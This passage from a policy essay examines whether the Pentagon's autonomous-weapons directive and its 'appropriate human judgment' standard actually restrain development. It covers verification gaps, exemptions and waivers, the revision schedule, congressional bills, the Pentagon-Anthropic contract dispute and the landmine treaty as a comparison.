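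Many critics want a treaty based on "meaningful human control", which Tan considers equally ambiguous. A treaty that only replaced "appropriate" with "meaningful" would leave officials with much the same decision. This objection applies less to proposals to ban weapons that target people, or to keep all autonomous weapons away from civilians, because they depend less on an adjective.

### Who judges compliance

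A government that promises appropriate human involvement also decides whether it has kept the promise, and outsiders can rarely check. Watts and his colleague Ingvild Bode catalogued air defences and loitering munitions using company brochures, official factsheets and news reports. Watts told the Lords committee that these sources show how a weapon could use autonomy, but that usually nobody can establish whether the weapon counts as autonomous, because the operator's role in authorising a strike "cannot be verified".

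His example is the Switchblade 300, a loitering munition weighing about 2.5 kilograms that Britain has ordered from the American company AeroVironment. The company says that operators must approve each strike and can call off an attack if a civilian appears. Company officials have also claimed that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". If a software update removed the approval step, the weapon would look the same from outside.

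Under IHL too, states review their own new weapons, usually in private, and decide for themselves which precautions were feasible. But outsiders can sometimes examine the result afterwards, as the judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal did with the shelling of Sarajevo and Dubrovnik. An internal Pentagon order gives them no comparable opportunity. The American answer, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, is that accountability stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the systems. Having to sign an approval may well make an official more careful, though less so if the public never learns that she signed.

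The 2023 revision made it easier to tell who decides inside the department. Scharre (2023), in an annotated copy of the directive in *NOTEWORTHY*, points out that nothing in the old purchasing process forced anyone to ask whether a weapon needed senior review. Officials must now document any exemption before formal development and again before fielding, and a working group advises on doubtful cases. This should catch weapons that would once have skipped review by mistake, but it does nothing to restrain a weapon that the whole department wants.

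### Whether the wording affects what gets built

Another complaint is that the standard regulates how people design and use autonomous weapons, but not whether they build them. Human Rights Watch and the clinic objected that the directive does not absolutely prohibit the development, production or use of any autonomous weapon. They are right, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports that assume such a ban exists.

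The International Human Rights Clinic warned that the directive could facilitate development. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, explained that the new version includes a flow chart and a clearer list of requirements, which give designers who check them off a road map to approval. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, welcomed the same changes for providing clarity and transparent governance. Both could be correct, because a clear procedure speeds up a weapon that meets the requirements and makes it harder to push through one that does not. Its effect on development therefore depends on how demanding the requirements are.

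Some of the Pentagon's requirements are fairly demanding. Scharre concludes that it cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography, which rules out a drone that roams until it finds a target. He also points to a new requirement to set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Reviewers may therefore have a limit on how often a weapon can make mistakes, even without a minimum for how much a person has to think.

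The political scientist Charli Carpenter saw something similar in the 2012 version. Writing on the blog Duck of Minerva days after its release, she found "more ambiguity and flexibility than structure" in most of it, and thought the requirement of a legal review was probably its strongest rule. IHL forbids weapons whose effects people cannot limit, and she argued that a weapon nobody can override might well be one of them, so lawyers who took the review seriously would have to address the campaigners' case. A commenter on her post predicted that the department would avoid this by promising to use such weapons only where their effects were limited. In their 2018 paper, American diplomats gave examples of such situations, including one in which the area is itself a military objective. The legal review therefore constrains weapons that nobody could use lawfully anywhere, but few weapons fit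 that description.

The testing rules are only as strict as their definition of failure. In 2012 an "unintended engagement" was a use of force that damaged people or objects the operators had not meant to target. Since 2023 it has been a use of force *against* such people or objects. Human Rights Watch and the clinic worried that the new wording leaves out unintended harm around a correct target. If the drone hit the right tank and wrecked a building next to it, testers might no longer have to record a failure. A defence official told them that the department had meant to broaden the term. That may be true, but the older wording covers damage to the building more clearly.

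The Senate committee's draft defence bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. But this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) broadens the complaint. It argues that the Geneva talks have focused so much on compliance with existing law that they risk playing down the wider importance of human control, and that they have not addressed weapons aimed at people. Most governments that use the standard would accept a weapon that complied with every rule of IHL. Better testing could not resolve their disagreement with the campaign, because the campaign objects to automated killing as such.

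### Exemptions and waivers

Human Rights Watch and the clinic also objected that too many weapons can avoid the senior review. They cited the waiver and the exempt classes of weapon, and pointed out that the directive binds only the Defense Department. It does not cover the CIA, which has flown armed drones for years. Exports need approval under ordinary arms-transfer rules, but once a weapon has left the country, the United States no longer has exclusive control over its use.

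The department widened the exemption for supervised defences in 2023. Under the old directive, Scharre explains, an exempt weapon had to be in the same place as the people it protected, so that someone could walk over and shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new version also exempts networked weapons located elsewhere. For weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, the department also left out the condition that they must be intercepting a sudden or massed attack. These weapons may fire only at equipment, which limits the danger, but that equipment can include helicopters with people aboard.

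The largest gap may be the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, because it depends on what counts as a "specific target group". Tan describes a brigade sending a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones are then allowed to search the area for individual tanks, they are doing what an autonomous weapon does, although they may never have gone through senior review. Tan adds that defence contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

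The directive also does not cover software that proposes targets, because such software is not a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. Otherwise the Pentagon could keep every munition semi-autonomous while software chose nearly all the targets and an officer approved long lists of them.

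Defenders reasonably reply that armed forces sometimes need a weapon within weeks, and that a recorded waiver is better than officials quietly ignoring the rule. Congress strengthened this argument by writing the proposed duty to report waivers into the defence act for fiscal year 2026. The argument is weaker as a defence of the semi-autonomous exemption, because a programme manager who classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous doesn't need a waiver.

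### How easily governments can change the standard

The American standard is departmental policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it, though it made few changes in the first decade. Human Rights Watch notes that the Pentagon reissued the 2012 text in 2017 without substantive change, and that the department's rules require it to update or cancel each directive within ten years. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 shortened this to an annual review, which CSIS describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

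Frequent revision could make the standard stricter as engineers learn how the weapons fail, but it could also let each administration loosen the standard at little political risk. The defence act for 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and give reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service, but this does not give Congress a veto.

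Human Rights Watch and the clinic instead want a national law that covers the whole government. Michael Horowitz, whom the Pentagon assigned to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he was less worried about the coming rewrite because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. But he too thought Congress could make a difference by writing the human role into law. Senator Mike Rounds argued for flexibility, predicting that new technology would make any such policy outdated within six months.

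The Senate committee's bill would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The House Armed Services Committee's version is less detailed and more deferential to the Pentagon, and would mostly tell it to update its own directive, according to the Arms Control Association. By mid-October the full House had passed a bill, while the Senate text was still the committee's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Enacting the Senate wording would make the phrase harder to delete quickly, but would not settle what it requires.

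The same Senate draft shows that legislators can set a fixed limit when they want one. It would flatly prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee evidently did not think an "appropriate" level of human judgment was precise enough for that decision. The ban may have been easier to agree on because no general wants to give up that decision, whereas many want drones that can keep fighting when jammed.

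### Rivalry and the accepted minimum

Watts fears that competition will weaken the standard. He reads British policy as assuming that if adversaries develop increasingly autonomous weapons, Britain will have to do the same. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have similarly said that competitors might compel the United States to develop such weapons. If each government reasons this way, the weapons will seem increasingly desirable to all of them.

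The word "appropriate" leaves the standard poorly protected against this pressure. If context determines how much human involvement is appropriate, that context includes the enemy's faster weapons, and a government could reduce the operator's role year by year without breaking its promise. Watts thinks something similar has already happened with air defences. As operators went from actively controlling these systems to passively supervising them, some seem to have lost track of how the systems made decisions. He cites research suggesting that this practice has shaped what people now regard as an appropriate level of control.

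The pressure to develop weapons quickly has not eased. On 30 November 2026, Pentagon planners set deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its approved mission includes rapidly building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Many of those will be remotely piloted, so the plan is stronger evidence of haste than of a lower standard.

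One reply is that armed forces have their own reasons to reject bad weapons, as Horowitz suggests. This is true of weapons that might hit their own side. A Patriot battery that shoots down a friendly pilot causes an immediate scandal within the army that owns it. A drone that mistakes a foreign farmer's tractor for a gun carrier causes that army much less trouble, so self-interest protects an army's own soldiers better than it protects foreign civilians.

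The evidence that the wording itself has weakened is mixed, since the Pentagon loosened some rules in 2023 and tightened others. One substantial revision in eleven years is not enough to establish a trend, but annual revisions will soon provide more data.

### The record of reviews

None of this shows whether the directive has stopped or changed a weapon. According to Human Rights Watch and the clinic, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The Congressional Research Service reached the same conclusion that year because the United States was not known to be developing such weapons. When the two organisations asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons but said that the department was constantly discussing which systems fall under the directive.

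As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing or has developed lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. There appears to be no public case in which the senior review led to a refusal, a delay or a redesign, and no publicly confirmed approval.

A rule can work by discouraging people from proposing a weapon, so the empty record does not prove that the standard does nothing, as critics tend to claim. A programme manager who expects two rounds of review by three senior officials may instead ask the engineers for a drone that waits for an operator's approval, and then she submits nothing for the officials to refuse. But the record would also be empty if nobody wanted such weapons yet, or if the exemptions covered everything the services did want.

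| Fact | If the directive restrains development | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| No weapon had needed senior review by 2019 | The services avoided designs that would have needed one | The exemptions covered what they wanted, or the technology was not ready |
| Nobody has reported that American forces have deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon | Reviewers were strict, or developers expected them to be | Commanders did not trust the software, or the deployment is secret |
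| Some drones wait for an operator although they could attack without one | Makers kept the approval step to stay semi-autonomous | Customers asked for it, or the recognition software was too weak |

Anduril's Altius drones are a real example of the last row. They can recognise and track targets by themselves and could plausibly count as autonomous weapons, according to Tan. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that once an Altius has identified a potential target, the operator must still decide whether to engage or abort. The directive might produce this kind of restraint, but Tan also observes that such policies often result from technical limitations. Without Anduril's design records, nobody outside the company can tell which reason mattered more.

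When a state abandons a weapon, the standard of human involvement is not necessarily the reason. Britain began developing the Fire Shadow loitering munition in the 2000s, cancelled a planned deployment to Afghanistan in 2012, and formally ended the programme at a reported loss of £95 million. Watts attributes the cancelled deployment to doubts about technical reliability.

Official reassurances are not reliable evidence of what the policy requires. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the directive does not require this. Horowitz (2025) had already rebutted the claim in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and the Congressional Research Service had repeated the correction three months before the official spoke. The official may have been describing current practice accurately. If so, practice is stricter than the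 policy, and commanders could relax it without any change to the directive.

Congress may already have better evidence. The defence act for 2025 requires a comprehensive report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. From these reports and the notices of waivers, the defence committees should be able to learn how many weapons officials have approved and how often they skipped the review. But a list of approvals wouldn't include the proposals that officials turned down or sent back, which are the cases that would show restraint.

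### Contract terms with AI companies

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic involved a contract with a fixed limit, unlike the directive's flexible phrase. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic would not remove its safeguard against use in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

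Under "any lawful use" terms, only the law and the Pentagon's own policy restrict how a model is used. No American policy forbids fully autonomous weapons, so a model could go into one if the weapon passed review or if the deputy secretary waived the review. The contractual ban would have applied in either case. The Pentagon's reaction suggests that it saw the ban as a real constraint, whereas it had operated under "appropriate levels of human judgment" for thirteen years. The reaction doesn't prove that the Pentagon was planning such a weapon, since it might have refused on principle to let a supplier decide how it fights.

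A company's limits on the use of its models also last only as long as the customer tolerates them. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains that the June memorandum directs agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies. Other suppliers can then replace them. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian research centre CIGI, reports that the affair gave momentum to start-ups that want to put such models into weapons.

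OpenAI tried to set a technical limit. Its head of national security said that the company's agreement with the Pentagon allows only cloud-based use, and that autonomous weapons need a model running on the device itself, so its models could not be integrated directly into them. The company can verify this limit more easily than a promise about human judgment, because it knows where its models run. But a model in a data centre could still help write a drone's target profile or propose the area to search, and the drone could then attack using simpler software on board.

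### The landmine ban

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is the clearest example of a fixed rule in this field. It defines these mines as ones designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Members may not use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer them under any circumstances. They must destroy their stocks within four years of joining and report on their progress every year. An official can tell whether a new mine is allowed by asking what sets it off, without having to decide how much human judgment would be appropriate.

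Little in the record of Directive 3000.09 compares with the results of the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and most of the countries that once made anti-personnel mines have stopped. American mine policy, which rests on presidential decisions, has been much less stable. Obama restricted the weapons in 2014, Trump lifted the restrictions in 2020, and Biden restored them in 2022.

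The treaty has serious limits. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, all important in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, never joined. The definition excludes mines designed to be set off by vehicles, and members have disagreed about anti-vehicle mines so sensitive that a person might trigger them. So a fixed rule also needs interpretation, though the dispute covers only a narrow range of devices.

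Members can also leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025, citing the threat from Russia, and had left by February 2026. Ukraine declared that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a withdrawal take effect during a war. Rivalry had lowered the minimum standard here too, much as Watts fears it will for autonomous weapons.

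Yet the withdrawals are also evidence that the treaty had restrained those five states. Each had to give six months' public notice and defend the decision at home before it could lawfully acquire the mines. A government bound only by "context-appropriate human involvement" could have decided that the context had changed, without having to withdraw from anything.

Such a line would be harder to draw for autonomous weapons. An inspector can physically examine a mine's fuse, but whether a drone waits for approval, or looks for people as well as tanks, may depend on a few files that its owner can replace overnight. A ban on weapons that target people would be clear on paper, but outsiders would struggle to detect violations before an attack. The landmine ban is therefore evidence that fixed wording can restrain governments that accept it, but weaker evidence that other governments could verify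 compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons.

The states most interested in autonomous weapons could also stay out of a treaty, as they did with mines. The November conference failed to agree on treaty negotiations, so supporters may look for another route. Stop Killer Robots points to Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members, 65 or more, call a negotiating conference without consensus. A treaty made that way would bind only the states that joined it, but it might influence the rest by affecting what their allies will buy, host or fight alongside.

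### What evidence would show restraint

The number of refusals would be a poor measure by itself of whether the standard restrains development. Suppose officials approved all six weapons they reviewed, but approved four of them only after the developers had cut the search time from two days to two hours. The directive would have restrained those four weapons a great deal, even though officials refused none. If officials had instead refused two of the six because they cost too much, those refusals would not be evidence that the standard restrains development.

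To find out whether concern about human judgment changed a weapon's design, investigators would most need records of the version its developers first proposed, the reviewers' objections and the version the armed forces received. A memo citing the directive as the reason for requesting a second sensor, a working video link or a smaller search area would be good evidence. So would a memo from a programme manager who dropped an autonomous mode to avoid the review, but investigators would have to look for it in the services' own design records because it would not be in the review files.

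Judging whether the standard restrains development would also require comparing decisions over time. If officials approved longer searches with weaker links each year while errors stayed as frequent, that would support Watts's fear about a falling minimum. If they allowed more only when tests showed fewer wrong attacks, the flexibility would be working as its defenders say. The Senate committee's proposed repository of failures and near misses, which the Arms Control Association describes, would help distinguish these cases if someone matched each incident with the review that approved the weapon.

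Much of this information could stay secret and still be useful, because cleared members of Congress could read it and publish the number of weapons that officials reviewed, approved, changed, refused and waived through. The Pentagon could release more detail about old cases. The search range of a drone that reviewers sent back ten years ago is probably of little use to an enemy now, and their reasons for sending it back would be the first public example of what "appropriate" has meant in practice.
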